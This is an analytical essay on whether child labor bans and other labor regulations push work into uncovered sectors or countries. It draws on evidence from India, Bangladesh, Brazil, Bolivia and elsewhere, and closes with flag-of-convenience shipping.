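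The finding for unregistered firms is less certain than it sounds. Only 2.5 percent of working-age people worked off the books in registered firms, so a 4 percent drop is about one working-age person in a thousand. Another 36 percent had informal jobs in unregistered firms. The estimates show a decline there too, of four to eight people in a thousand, but the margin of error is about as large. That margin includes an increase big enough to absorb everyone who left off-the-books work in registered firms. The study therefore shows no sign of leakage but cannot rule it out. It also covers only 23 departments, and its results are less precise when Pignatti allows for each department's outcomes being correlated across years.

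### Would these firms have been informal anyway?

By the estimate cited earlier, informal activity makes up a third to two-thirds of developing economies, but regulation may not be the main cause. La Porta and Shleifer (2014) argue that most informal firms are so unproductive that they could not survive if they paid taxes and legal wages, and that most would be just as small and poor without the regulations. Such firms do not add to the leakage rate, however many there are.

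An experiment in Sri Lanka supports this view. De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2013) offered informal firms information about registering and reimbursement of the direct costs, but almost none registered. When they added a payment worth two months of a typical firm's profits, about half did. The cost and trouble of registering evidently did not keep most of these firms informal, though the prospect of later taxes may have.

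Brazil offers more support for the view that regulation matters. Almost half of informal workers there, as in Mexico, work for registered firms, which can clearly survive in the formal economy. Santos reports that large firms also hire informally, though less often, and that informal workers resemble formal ones in age, education and gender. A study described by Otero-Cortés (2022) found a wage gap of only 7.8 percent between formal and informal employees in Brazil.

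Keeping a worker off the books can also save a Brazilian firm a lot of money. Payroll taxes are 68 to 97 percent of wages, according to an Inter-American Development Bank article. At the low end, registering one worker at R$1,334 a month, the average wage in Lira and colleagues' sample, would cost about R$900 a month in tax. Inspectors visit roughly 5 percent of establishments a year. Fines averaged R$1,794 per inspected establishment, or about R$9,000 for each of the fifth that were fined. A firm certain to be fined R$9,000 if inspected would therefore expect to pay about R$450 a year in fines, or half a month's tax on one worker. It might also owe back taxes, which can be much larger than the fine.

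In Colombia, by contrast, only about one in fifteen informal workers has a job in a registered firm, so the same regulations could be responsible for much less of the informality there. We can learn little from a country's total level of informality about how much of it the law caused.

Ulyssea (2018) estimated the mix of informal firms in Brazil with a model in which firms choose whether to register and whether to hire each worker formally. About 9 percent of informal firms were productive enough to thrive in the formal sector but could not afford to enter it. Another 42 percent could have survived as formal firms but earned more by staying informal. The rest, nearly half, were too unproductive to survive as formal firms. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and the firms that chose informality may have been avoiding taxes rather than labor law.

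## Why a weakly enforced child labor ban can raise child labor

In Welch's model of the minimum wage, people who lost covered jobs crowded into uncovered ones, but the number who wanted work stayed at 1,000. A ban on child labor can increase the number of people who want work if it lowers children's wages without stopping employers from hiring them.

### Families that need the money

*The Economics of Child Labor* (Basu and Van, 1998) makes two assumptions. The substitution axiom is that adults and children can do each other's work, although a child may get less done in a day. The luxury axiom is that parents send children to work only when the family would otherwise have less than the minimum it needs to live on.

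Basu and Van showed that under these assumptions, the same economy can settle into either of two states. Suppose every family in a district has one adult and two children and needs 30 rupees a day. A child does half as much work as an adult, and employers spend a total of 32 rupees a day on wages for each family, however many of its members they hire. If everyone works, the adult earns 16 rupees and each child earns 8, so the family needs both children's pay to reach 30. If no children work, labor is scarcer and the adult earns the whole 32, so the parents have no reason to send the children to work.

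If every employer obeyed a ban, this district would move from the first state to the second, and nobody would then want to break the ban. But if the scarcity of labor raised the adult wage only to 24 rupees, the ban would leave every family 6 rupees short.

*Child Labor and Economic Development* (Edmonds and Theoharides, 2020) describes evidence that fits the luxury axiom, even though the axiom is an extreme view of how parents behave. In Ecuador, a lottery gave some poor families cash worth 7 percent of their monthly spending, and paid work by their children fell by 78 percent. The cash was less than the children could have earned, so these families accepted a lower income to keep their children out of work.

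Poverty is only part of the explanation. When a program in the Philippines gave families of child laborers equipment and other productive assets, some children who had not been child laborers became child laborers, probably because they now had work to do at home.

### What a small fine does to wages

An employer who risks a fine for hiring a child will pay the child less. If employers compete for workers and could otherwise pay a child the full value of the work, then

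*child's wage = value of the child's work − (chance of detection × fine)*

Suppose a child's work is worth 10 rupees a day, the chance of detection on any day is one in a thousand, and the fine is 3,000 rupees. The expected fine is 3 rupees a day, so employers cut the wage from 10 rupees to 7. A family that is 20 rupees a day short of subsistence needs two working children before the ban and three after it.

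Basu (2004) showed that a fine can increase child labor in this way, but that the effect reverses as the fine gets larger. The table shows both effects for a family with four children.

| Expected fine per day | Child's wage | Children at work | Earned by the children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the expected fine is 8 rupees, all four children work and the family is still 12 rupees short. When it is 10 rupees, employers gain nothing by hiring a child, so child labor ends, but the family loses the 20 rupees it needed. The family is then better off only if adult wages rise enough, as in the district with two possible states.

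The table keeps the value of a child's work at 10 rupees. But in the full model, the extra children compete with one another and with adults, which lowers everyone's wages and pushes still more children into work. Perumal adds in *Good intentions, poor outcomes* that some employers will stop hiring children, so fewer employers will compete for the children who still need work.

Bribes have the same effect on wages as fines. An employer who regularly pays an inspector to ignore two child workers can recover the money by paying the children less, even if no court imposes a penalty.

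### A ban that covers only some jobs

Most child labor laws cover paid jobs outside the family better than work on the family's own farm. *The impact of minimum age of employment regulation on child labor and schooling* (Edmonds and Shrestha, 2012) shows that such a law may leave total child labor unchanged. The child moves from a paid job to the family farm, while an adult in the family does the reverse. The family's income stays the same, and the child has no more time for school.

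A family can switch a child to work at home and an adult to an outside job only if it has useful work for the child at home and the adult is free to take the job. Edmonds and Shrestha looked for signs of this switch at the legal working age in 59 countries and found none, which suggests that governments were not enforcing their laws.

Suppose 40 children work in a town's workshops and 60 work on nearby farms. A ban moves the 40 to the farms, and 20 adults, who together do as much work as the 40 children, move from the farms to the workshops. Child labor falls by 40 in the workshops and rises by 40 on the farms, so the leakage rate is 1.

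The result changes if people cannot move freely between farm work and manufacturing. Bharadwaj and colleagues point out that people in India often find manufacturing jobs through relatives or members of their caste, and that some of these jobs require skills that are expensive to learn. Farm work is easier to enter. So adults on the farms cannot fully replace the children in the workshops, and the workshops keep hiring children at a lower wage.

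Consider 20 families that are each 20 rupees a day short. Each has two children in the workshops at 10 rupees a day, 40 children in all, and none on the farms, which pay only 7. If the ban lowers the workshop wage to 7, each family needs three working children, or 60 in all. They might divide in either of these ways:

| | Workshops | Farms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 40 | 0 | 40 |
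| After it, if most new workers go to farms | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| After it, if more stay in workshops | 42 | 18 | 60 |

In the second row the leakage rate is 25 ÷ 5, or 5, even though only five children's jobs have moved. The work of the other 20 children on the farms is a supply response. In the third row child labor has risen in both places, so there is no decrease to divide by and the leakage rate has no meaning.

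### India's 1986 act

India's 1986 act banned child labor only in listed trades, such as beedi rolling, match making and power-loom weaving, and largely exempted agriculture and family businesses. About 12 percent of children aged 10 to 13 worked, and only 8 to 10 percent of those had jobs that the act prohibited, so the ban applied directly to roughly one child in a hundred in that age group.

The act also regulated some of the work it allowed. Outside family businesses, employers had to give children an hour's rest for every three hours of work, and could not have them work overtime or between 8 p.m. and 7 a.m. These rules could have made children more expensive to employ, and so lowered their wages, well beyond the prohibited trades.

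Employers knew about the law. In January 1987, arrests in Firozabad, a center of glass bangle making, made the national news. Some employers found ways around the law. Human Rights Watch described factories that sent work home with parents, which the law permitted. A newspaper reported in 1994 that a false certificate of a child's age cost 100 rupees.

Bharadwaj and colleagues estimated the act's effect on child labor using national household surveys from 1983, before the ban, and from 1987–88 and 1993–94, after it. The surveys recorded each person's main activity over the previous year. The researchers counted paid work, farm work and work in a family business as child labor, but not household chores.

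Child labor was falling throughout this period as Indian incomes rose. The study therefore tests whether it fell more slowly than it would have without the act, and the "increases" it reports are relative to a comparison group. The decline has continued, but about 5 million Indian children aged 5 to 17, or about 2 percent, were still working according to official survey figures that Telangana Today cited in 2026.

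### Younger children and older ones

The study's simplest comparison is between children aged 10 to 13, whom the act covered, and those aged 14 to 17, whom it did not. In an October 2015 draft, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the younger group's probability of working rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to the older group's, which is 22 percent of the younger group's rate before the ban.

The ban explains this only if the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without it. Only one detailed survey was done before the ban, which is too few to test this properly. Broader national figures from 1977–78 suggest that the trends were parallel before the ban, but those figures are for the age groups 5 to 14 and 15 to 29.

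A larger problem is that the younger children started from a much lower rate. In 1983, 19.5 percent of all children aged 10 to 17 worked. If the two age groups were about the same size, this implies that roughly 12 percent of the younger children and 27 percent of the older ones worked. If growing prosperity then reduced both rates by a sixth, the younger group's rate would fall by about 2 points and the older group's by about 4.5. The younger group's rate would appear to rise by 2.5 points relative to the older group's, even if the ban had no effect. This could account for almost the whole estimate.

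Two narrower comparisons also give weaker results and add no support for a large effect. Comparing only 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds produced a much smaller estimate that was no longer statistically significant, though employers may have had trouble telling the two ages apart. In a survey that ran from six months before the ban to six months after it, the relative increase was 0.3 points, also too small to distinguish from chance, though the act may have needed more time to affect families.

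### Children with younger and older siblings

The researchers regard this first comparison as only suggestive. Their main method compares children of the same age whose siblings have different ages. If a ten-year-old has a twelve-year-old brother, the ban may have reduced the brother's wages, whereas it does not apply to a fifteen-year-old brother. The model predicts that a ten-year-old with a twelve-year-old brother is more likely to have to work than one with a fifteen-year-old brother.

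They therefore compared children who had a sibling aged 10 to 13 with children whose siblings were all outside that age range. They set the lower limit at 10 because only 1.6 percent of younger children worked, so few families could lose wages from them. Comparing children of the same age avoids the problem of different starting rates, and the comparison group included children with younger siblings and children with older ones.

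After the ban, having a sibling in the affected age range raised the probability that a child aged 10 to 13 worked by 0.9 percentage points, or 7.8 percent of the rate before the ban. For children aged 6 to 9, it raised the probability by 0.4 points, or a quarter of their much lower rate before the ban.

These averages include many families in which the sibling did not work. Before the ban, 15.3 percent of the children aged 6 to 9 with a sibling in the affected age range lived with a working sibling under 14, compared with 1.1 percent of the others. If the whole effect came from the additional 14 percent who lived with a working sibling, the increase among those children was nearly 3 points.

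Two checks make the sibling result more convincing. The researchers found no similar effect when they compared siblings outside the affected age range, or when they pretended the ban had started between the 1987–88 and 1993–94 surveys. If families with more children, or with children closer in age, had generally changed how they used their children's time, at least one of these tests should have shown it.

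The government also adopted a new education policy in 1986, which could have changed child labor at the same time as the ban. If it drew 10- to 13-year-olds into school, their siblings might have gone to work in their place. The researchers found similar results in states that the main school-improvement program affected less, so the education policy does not seem to be the explanation.

The size of the estimate changed somewhat between versions of the study. A Cato Institute research brief based on a 2013 version reported a sibling effect of 0.8 percentage points, or 5.6 percent of the earlier rate. Bharadwaj and colleagues reached the same main conclusion in their 2020 article.

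The 2013 abstract by Bharadwaj and colleagues reported that households ended up worse off in their spending, calorie intake and assets. But the published article reports no economically meaningful change in outcomes such as assets or calories, and a fall in schooling only among younger children. This fits the model quite well, since families in it send just enough children to work to get back to the minimum they need.

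### Did the fine really lower wages?

The model works only if the ban made children's wages fall. In the 2015 draft, Bharadwaj and colleagues estimate that it lowered them by 7.8 percent relative to the wages of older workers. (This happens to be the same figure as the sibling effect on employment.)

A small expected penalty would have been enough to do this. A child who earned 10 rupees a day for 250 days would make 2,500 rupees a year, and 7.8 percent of that is 195 rupees. At the maximum fine of 20,000 rupees, an employer with one child worker would expect to lose about that much a year if the annual chance of conviction were about 1 percent.

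Employers in India may not have faced even that chance. Between 2002 and 2008, inspectors found about 163,000 violations, but only about 8,700 cases, or 5 percent, ended in conviction. At that rate, inspectors would have had to catch nearly one such employer in five every year to reach that chance. Bribes and fear of prison may have made up the difference, but nobody has measured either.

The wage data are limited as well. The surveys recorded wages only for people who worked for an employer, which excluded 96 percent of the children aged 10 to 17. The average wage could also have fallen because the mix of working children changed. If rising incomes let families take their best-paid children out of work first, the remaining children would earn less on average even if no child's wage had changed. The researchers found no such shift when they compared the children's education, but years of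 schooling are a poor measure of how fast a child can weave or roll beedis.

A wage cut of 7.8 percent also seems too small to explain the 22 percent relative increase in the simple comparison, because families would need only about 8.5 percent more child labor to earn the same money. A fall in adult wages, which the model also predicts, could have made families need more money from their children. But the different starting rates of younger and older children are a simpler explanation for much of the gap.

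### Inspections and hours

If fines lowered wages, the effect should be larger where inspectors were more active. The researchers divided states into two groups by the number of inspections per child in prohibited work. The sibling effect was 1.4 points larger in the states with more inspections, and there was no effect in the others. They found a similar difference between states with many workers in the prohibited industries and states with few. Both differences were significant only at the 10 percent level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require.

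The inspection figures cover 1997 to 2005, but the last household survey ended in June 1994. Between those dates, the Supreme Court ordered the states to enforce the law. The comparison is valid only if the states that inspected most after the order had also inspected most before it. States could also have sent out more inspectors because child labor there had been slow to fall, which would reverse cause and effect.

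The totals are hard to reconcile. The later series averages about 260,000 inspections a year, about twenty times the 13,090 in the Ministry of Labour's figures for 1996–97. Inspections may have increased that much after the court's order, or the two figures may cover different things.

The surveys also did not record hours. They asked how many days each person had worked in the past week, but nearly all the answers were zero or seven. A girl who went from helping on the farm three days a week to four might change from "in school" to "working" in the data, although she had been doing both all along. Some of the increase may therefore be extra work by children who already worked.

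The total hours children worked could have fallen even if more children worked. For example, if 100 children worked ten hours a day before the act and 108 worked eight hours a day after it, the number of working children would have risen by 8 percent while their total hours fell from 1,000 to 864 a day. The act limited overtime and night work, so hours may have fallen somewhat, but a large drop is unlikely because enforcement was weak.

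### Supply response or leakage?

The study provides reasonable evidence that families responded to the ban by sending more children to work. The sibling comparison identifies children who went to work because someone else in the family probably earned less, and the effect was larger in poorer families, as the luxury axiom predicts. The effect is modest, however, and its size is uncertain because the ban may also have affected the comparison families. If it lowered adult wages, those families would also have sent more children to work, and the true increase would be larger than the estimate.

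The evidence for leakage from prohibited to permitted jobs is much weaker. In the simple comparison, work in permitted occupations rose by 2.3 percentage points relative to older children. Children moving from prohibited jobs to farms or family workshops can explain at most about 1 point of that rise, because only about 1 percent of children aged 10 to 13 had prohibited jobs. The rest must be new workers or the effect of the different starting rates.

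Prohibited work rose by 0.4 points in the simple comparison and did not change in the sibling comparison. Some children may have left prohibited jobs while others took their places, but neither comparison shows a decrease from which to calculate a leakage rate.

Most of the additional work in the sibling comparison was in household production. This could include beedi rolling or silk winding that a factory had sent home, but it also includes ordinary work on a family farm. The researchers counted all home-based work as permitted, whatever the industry, because the act exempted it. In their figures, a boy who moved from rolling beedis in a workshop to rolling them at home would look the same as one who had started herding the family's goats.

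The surveys also do not cover the period with the clearest reports of leakage, because the Varanasi prosecutions began three years after the last survey.

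## Where working children went after bans in Bangladesh, Brazil and Bolivia

The Indian surveys show how many children worked after the 1986 act, but not where children went after leaving prohibited jobs. In Bangladesh, United Nations agencies looked for children whom garment factories had dismissed in the early 1990s. People often cite the agencies' findings as an example of a campaign against child labor that harmed children, although very little published evidence supports those findings.

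### The Harkin bill

The dismissals followed a proposed American import ban rather than a new law in Bangladesh. The country already prohibited factories from employing children under 14, but many ignored the rule. In 1992 Tom Harkin, an American senator, introduced a bill to ban imports of goods made by children under 15. Some factories hid their child workers from American buyers, and others dismissed them. The dismissals increased sharply when Harkin reintroduced the bill in 1993. Congress never passed it, but factory owners had reason to worry. According to UNICEF's *State of the World's Children* (1997), 60 percent of the industry's output, worth about $900 million, went to the United States in 1994.

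UNICEF estimated that 50,000 to 75,000 children under 14, most of them girls, worked in the industry in 1992, and that employers dismissed about 50,000. The second figure may have come from the employers, who had reason to make the bill look harmful. *Thank You Mr. Harkin, Sir!*, by the photographer Shahidul Alam, quotes an October 1994 press release in which they said that 50,000 children had lost their jobs because of the bill.

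Susan Bissell, a former UNICEF worker studying the children for a doctorate, told the University of Queensland (1998) that estimates of how many were dismissed ranged from 50,000 to 200,000. The top of that range looks impossible if Nielsen (2005) is right that the factories had employed only 50,000 to 100,000 children.

In *Elimination of Child Labor in the Garment Industry Bangladesh*, Reja (2017) subtracts the 9,546 child workers that a survey found in late 1995 from the 50,000 to 60,000 employed in 1993, and concludes that factories dismissed about 51,000. But children who were 12 or 13 in mid-1993 had turned 14 by the time of the survey, so it would not have counted them as child workers even if they had kept their jobs.

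The survey probably missed children too. Saleha, an underage worker whom Alam interviewed, had hidden under tables, in a locked toilet and on the roof while foreign buyers toured her factory. By 2003, the survey and later monitoring had identified 27,951 children in the factories, nearly three times the number in the survey alone. Some had presumably started work after 1995, but others may already have been working there during the survey.

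### The stone-crushing claim

UNICEF's report mentions a study that traced some of the dismissed children and found that some of those it traced were in prostitution or in unsafe workshops that paid less than the garment factories. A separate panel in the report says that UNICEF, the ILO and local organizations made follow-up visits and learned that children had turned to "stone-crushing, street hustling and prostitution".

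Neither passage reports how many children the investigators found, how they chose them or how many did each kind of work. Such visits can show that some children ended up in worse jobs, but not that most did. Investigators in Dhaka would also have had more trouble finding a girl who had gone back to her village than a boy selling things on the street.

Later accounts dropped the word "some". Alam wrote that the visits had found the displaced children working at stone-crushing and street hustling. Reja wrote that most of the children removed from the industry ended up in hazardous conditions, citing a 2004 article worded almost identically to UNICEF's panel. But UNICEF and the ILO, whose visits had given rise to the claim, treated it as unproven in a 2004 evaluation that Reja also quotes. They referred to "much speculation" that many of the children had taken up more hazardous work.

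Children in Bangladesh were already breaking stones for reasons other than losing garment work. UNICEF cites a 1995 study that found children in more than 300 kinds of urban jobs outside the export sector, including stone-breaking. An investigator who found a former garment worker at a stone yard would still need to know how many garment workers had gone there, and how many would have gone without a ban.

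Alam's own interviews suggest the children's paths varied. Moyna, a ten-year-old orphan, had supported herself and her grandmother, but both now depended on relatives. She pointed out boys from the garment factories who had found jobs in welding and bicycle factories. Girls usually stayed at home to do housework and look after younger children, and many married early to ease their families' money problems.

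If the aim was to end child labor, a boy who moved from sewing to welding counts as leakage. Moyna does not count, because she stopped working, even though losing her job left her worse off. A girl who took over the housework counts only if the definition of child labor includes chores, which the Indian study left out. UNICEF also reported that several mothers had to give up their jobs to look after dismissed children, so those families lost two incomes.

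UNICEF called the episode "a classic case of good motives gone wrong", and people often cite it as proof that trade threats hurt the children they are meant to help. Nielsen disputes the usual lessons, and one reason to doubt them is that the same threat helped bring the factory owners to an agreement that offered children schooling and money. The first dismissals probably did so much damage because they came without that support.

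### The agreement of 1995

In July 1995, after two years of negotiations, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association signed an agreement with UNICEF and the ILO. Its member factories would stop hiring children under 14 and remove those they already employed within four months. To prevent another round of sudden dismissals, the factories had to keep the children until the partners had surveyed the factories and arranged alternatives. Children who enrolled in special schools would receive 300 taka a month, about $7, and factories would offer the children's jobs to qualified adults in their families.

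The stipend replaced very different shares of children's earnings. Alam reported that young helpers agreed to work for about 500 taka a month, so the stipend covered 60 percent of their pay. Sabeena, a 13-year-old machine operator and her family's main breadwinner, earned 2,200 taka with overtime, of which the stipend would have covered 14 percent. The schools also stopped at grade five, which she had already finished. She stayed at the factory and studied with a private tutor from eleven at night.

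Shahjahan, another child Alam met, attended one of the schools and collected the stipend, so the program's records would have listed him as a success, but he also worked nine and a half hours a day in a tailoring shop.

Inspectors trained by the ILO checked the factories only for children, not for wages or working conditions, which made it easier to win the owners' trust. New Tactics, a human rights project, reports that the share of factories using child labor fell from 42.5 percent in 1995 to 4.5 percent in 2000. In the first nine months of 2003, inspectors found only 49 children. The agreement's partners had proposed a $1,000 penalty for violations, but the association accepted only $100. The fear of losing foreign orders was probably a stronger deterrent than either amount.

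These figures depend on guesses about age, since few children had birth records. Alam found that factories judged age by size, so a tall 12-year-old could keep her job while a malnourished girl who was old enough to work might lose hers.

The monitors removed more children from the factories than the program helped afterward. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Mainstreaming the Verification and Monitoring System for the Elimination of Child Labor* reports that 27,923 children had been withdrawn by 2004. But according to ILO figures that Reja quotes, only 8,517 had enrolled in school, 2,035 had completed skills training and 451 families had received small loans. New Tactics gives a higher enrollment of 9,740 by May 1998. Even that leaves about 18,000 children who never enrolled, and neither source says what they did instead. Children who had lost their jobs before registration began, including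 most of those in the original dismissals, were not eligible for help.

Reja blames slow funding for part of this, because children who had to wait for a school place left to find other work. The agreement's steering committee met 26 times in 1996 but only three or four times a year from 1997 to 1999. The association also kept trade unions out of the monitoring, although a strong union had helped American officials police work done at home in the men's clothing industry.

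The U.S. government contributed about $2.1 million, or $75 for each child withdrawn, and the other partners also contributed. When the ILO adapted the program for other countries, it dropped the monthly stipend because of the cost. Families got vocational training and access to loans instead, neither of which replaces a child's wage right away.

### Garment factories outside the agreement

The agreement covered only members of the exporters' association. Many smaller, unregistered factories filled orders for member factories. The monitors did not visit these smaller factories, and the association acknowledged that children worked in them.

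A member factory that removed its children could therefore still sell clothes that children had made. It is unclear whether the agreement increased child labor in unregistered factories, because nobody counted the children there before and after it. The count of 49 children in 2003 is good evidence that child labor had nearly ended in the factories the agreement covered, but it can't be used to calculate a leakage rate because it doesn't measure how much of that labor moved elsewhere.

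The U.S. Department of Labor's *2002 Findings on the Worst Forms of Child Labor* reported that Bangladesh seldom enforced its child labor laws outside the garment export industry. The 2023 edition still listed children in informal garment work and stone-breaking there.

Children may also have returned to the export factories. Researchers wrote in a column for The Himalayan Times that their data showed the industry had yet to keep its promises. They argued that a 77 percent increase in the industry's minimum wage after the Rana Plaza collapse had made the jobs more attractive to young girls. If so, higher pay increased the supply of child workers, whereas in the wage model of the Indian ban, lower pay increased it. Both effects are possible, because a raise may tempt families that could manage without the money.

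### Brazil's higher working age

In December 1998 Brazil raised its minimum working age from 14 to 16. Children who had already turned 14 could go on working legally, while those who turned 14 just afterward had to wait until they were 16. The effect of this ban is easier to isolate than that of India's, because children born a few weeks apart should otherwise be much alike.

Bargain and Boutin made this comparison in a 2021 article and detected no overall effect on child labor. They found suggestive evidence of a decline in regions with more labor inspections, which they took as a sign that many employers elsewhere had not complied. Piza and Souza estimated that the same reform made boys about 4 percentage points less likely to work, mostly because fewer had informal jobs.

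These results conflict less than they appear to. Only children born close to the cutoff are useful for the comparison, so the margin of error is wide, and Bargain and Boutin's result does not rule out a modest decline. But it does mean that Piza and Souza's estimate is too uncertain to prove that the law worked.

Piza and Souza found that informal work fell, whereas it should have risen if the ban had pushed boys out of registered jobs and into unregistered ones. Inspectors could have caused this drop without reaching unregistered firms, because so many of Brazil's informal workers have jobs in registered firms.

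Some Brazilian families also received grants that helped replace a child's wages. UNICEF described a program in the Federal District, around the capital, that paid poor families the equivalent of the minimum wage if their children missed no more than two days of school a month. It cost less than 1 percent of the district's budget and greatly reduced the dropout rate. Such grants should not distort a comparison of children born weeks apart, since both groups could benefit, but they may have made the law easier for families to obey.

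### Bolivia's legalization of child work

Bolivia tried the opposite policy in 2014, keeping 14 as its official minimum working age but letting younger children work with permits. Children of 10 and 11 could work for themselves, and those of 12 and 13 could also work for others. A national union of working children had campaigned for legal recognition, arguing that poor children would work whether or not it was legal. The new law entitled working children to the adult minimum wage, safe conditions and two paid hours a day for study.

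*The Impact of Expanding Worker Rights to Informal Workers* (Lakdawala, Martínez Heredia and Vera-Cossio, 2023) used household surveys to compare children just under 14 with those just over it, before and after Bolivia's law changed. Relative to the older group, the younger children became nearly 4 percentage points less likely to work, a fall of about 16 percent, and worked fewer hours. The effect faded after 2018, when Bolivia reversed key parts of the law.

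Surprisingly, children worked less after their work was legalized. Lakdawala and colleagues doubt that this was because minimum wages and paid study time made children too expensive to hire. Most of the children worked for informal employers who had little reason to comply, and neither their pay nor their safety improved by a statistically significant amount.

Inspections explain the decline better. The law told labor inspectors to check for child workers during their regular visits, and child labor inspections doubled between 2013 and 2017. An employer caught employing a 12-year-old might also have to answer for unregistered adults and other violations. The decline was largest near the labor ministry's regional offices, where inspectors could visit most easily.

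The survey results suggest that much of the work ended rather than moving out of inspectors' sight. Child work fell at fixed workplaces outside the home but did not change in homes or in mobile jobs. If children had moved from workshops into homes, as they did in Varanasi, work at home should have risen. The survey data also came from families rather than employers, so it could include work that inspectors never saw.

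However, there was some sign that child labor had moved to less visible employers. Children who still had jobs tended to work in smaller firms than before, and inspectors are less likely to visit small firms. Some parents may also have stopped reporting their children's work after hearing about the inspections.

The comparison could also overstate the decline. Suppose employers replaced some 13-year-olds with 14-year-olds, so that the share working fell by 2 percentage points in the younger group and rose by 2 in the older one. The gap between the groups would change by 4 points, but the total number of working children would stay about the same.

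The researchers found no change in schooling, household chores, adult work or family income, so it is unclear what the children did with the time they no longer spent working, or how their families managed without their wages. The effect on income may have been too small for the surveys to detect.

### Places where child labor fell

Hong Kong had almost eliminated child labor by the time of UNICEF's 1997 report. Inspectors made more than 250,000 workplace visits in 1986 and ran special campaigns each year to find children. Young workers had to carry photo identity cards, which avoided the guesswork about age that weakened Bangladesh's program. Welfare payments gave poor families a minimum income. Hong Kong was also rich and almost entirely urban, so a poor country with many farms could not expect the same results from the same measures.

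For years, Uzbekistan's government sent children to the cotton fields for about two and a half months each harvest. In 2022 the ILO declared Uzbek cotton free of systemic child and forced labor. The government could stop most of the practice because it had been the one ordering children to work, whereas a private employer under a ban still has a reason to get the work done somewhere else.

UNICEF credits Western countries' success in reducing child labor in the early twentieth century partly to enforced labor laws combined with compulsory schooling. It also mentions rising incomes and machines that made children less useful to employers. The laws' contribution is hard to establish. The economic historian Carolyn Moehling found in 1999 that minimum-age laws contributed little to the decline in American child labor between 1880 and 1910.

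Inspection does not always help. It was associated with less child labor in Bolivia but with a larger sibling effect in India, probably because Indian employers expected only small fines. A Bolivian workshop with many other violations to hide risked more if inspected, so not hiring the child was safer.

Income support and schools matter most after a child has lost a job, and the Bangladeshi program shows how easily they can fail. The money has to be enough, and it has to come before the family finds the child other work. The Ecuadorian lottery showed that it doesn't have to match the child's full wage, but the $7 a month paid in Bangladesh could not replace the wages of a girl who supported her whole family.

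Even a successful program is limited by how many child workers it covers. UNICEF thought that probably less than 5 percent of the world's child workers were in export industries. Child labor nearly disappeared from Bangladesh's monitored garment factories during the 1990s, but *Child Labour in Bangladesh* (Khanam 2006) found that it rose in the country as a whole that decade, while it fell in India and Pakistan.

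The ILO and UNICEF estimate that 138 million children aged 5 to 17 worldwide were in child labor in 2024, down from 246 million in 2000. About 54 million of the children in 2024 did hazardous work. Agriculture accounted for 61 percent of the 2024 total and industry for 13 percent, so a ban enforced only in factories would miss most working children even if none of the factory work moved.

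## Production abroad and ships under foreign flags

A country's labor law normally applies only within its borders, but its shops can still sell goods made abroad. Leakage across borders occurs when a rule reduces a practice in one country, the practice grows in another as a result, and the same buyers still get the product. At least one American firm moved production of a product line abroad when the industry codes banned industrial homework in the 1930s.

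Most production that moves abroad does so for reasons other than labor rules. Suppose sewing a shirt costs $6 at home and $6.50 abroad, including $1 for freight and $2 in tariffs. If a new limit on working hours adds 70 cents to the cost at home, the factory moves because of the limit. But if the tariff had been only $1, the shirt would have cost $5.50 from abroad, and the factory would have moved without the limit. When a tariff cut and an hours limit take effect in the same year, researchers cannot tell from a count of lost jobs which one caused the losses.

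### Do stricter standards drive production away?

Economists have mostly studied this question by looking at foreign investment. Comparisons between countries generally find that strict protection against dismissal deters foreign firms, which expect to pay for redundancies if business goes badly. But countries with strict laws also differ from others in wages, taxes and much else.

During the 1990s, activists campaigned against sweatshops in Indonesia that made goods for Western brands. Harrison and Scorse (2010) compared wages in foreign-owned and exporting factories in the targeted regions and industries with wages elsewhere, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose considerably in the targeted factories. Investment and profits fell, and small plants became more likely to close, but Harrison and Scorse found no significant loss of employment. This suggests that the higher wages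 did not drive much of the work to other countries, since that should have reduced employment, at least eventually.

Governments may also weaken their own standards to keep investors, in what is called a race to the bottom. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) examined 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when labor standards fell in other countries, they tended to fall at home too. The pattern was stronger for enforcement than for written law, perhaps because a government can keep its labor code and quietly stop inspecting. But a worldwide recession could also weaken enforcement in many countries at once.

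Im and McLaren reach a more reassuring result in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights*. In their model, governments choose how much bargaining power to give workers. Stronger rights give workers a larger share of the profits but drive some multinationals to rival countries. Making international business cheaper does not change the rights that the model's governments choose. An earlier version (2021) cites the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who suggested that the race to the bottom is a myth useful to activists and to companies avoiding blame.

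Whether governments compete by weakening labor rights may depend on the right. Messerschmidt and Janz, in *Unravelling the ‘race to the bottom’ argument*, expect governments to weaken rights that cost firms money immediately, such as overtime pay, while improving collective bargaining rights under international pressure. By that reasoning, governments would also weaken a ban on child labor or very long hours if it forced employers to replace cheap labor with expensive labor.

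### Ships that change flags

A factory that moves abroad has to find a building and train new workers, but a shipowner can change the law that applies on board by filing papers. The ship keeps the same route and customers. A ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered, and that country sets most of the rules on crew pay, hours and safety. Some countries run open registries, which accept ships whose owners have no other connection to the country. Critics call these flags of convenience.

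Owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets at the start of 2026, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*. A year earlier, Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships, but only 562 of them, or 11 percent, flew the Greek flag (Hellenic Shipping News' *Greece Remains World’s Maritime Powerhouse in 2025*). The ten largest open registries account for 55 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*.

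A ship's flag can determine whether its crew has any rights under the law of the owner's country. The American company United Fruit carried bananas to American ports in ships that belonged to a Honduran subsidiary, flew the Honduran flag and had Honduran crews. When an American union tried to represent the crews, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *McCulloch v. Sociedad Nacional de Marineros de Honduras* (1963) that American law on union elections did not apply to them.

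Owners also change flags to pay less tax, so not every reflagged ship counts as leakage from labor law. But cheaper crews were a major reason for reflagging, and some governments responded by relaxing their own rules. In 1987 Norway opened a second register that let shipowners hire foreign sailors on wages negotiated in the sailors' own countries. This looks like a race to the bottom, as one should expect in shipping, where changing a ship's flag costs so little. But a Filipino sailor who earns less than a Norwegian may still earn far more than work ashore would pay.

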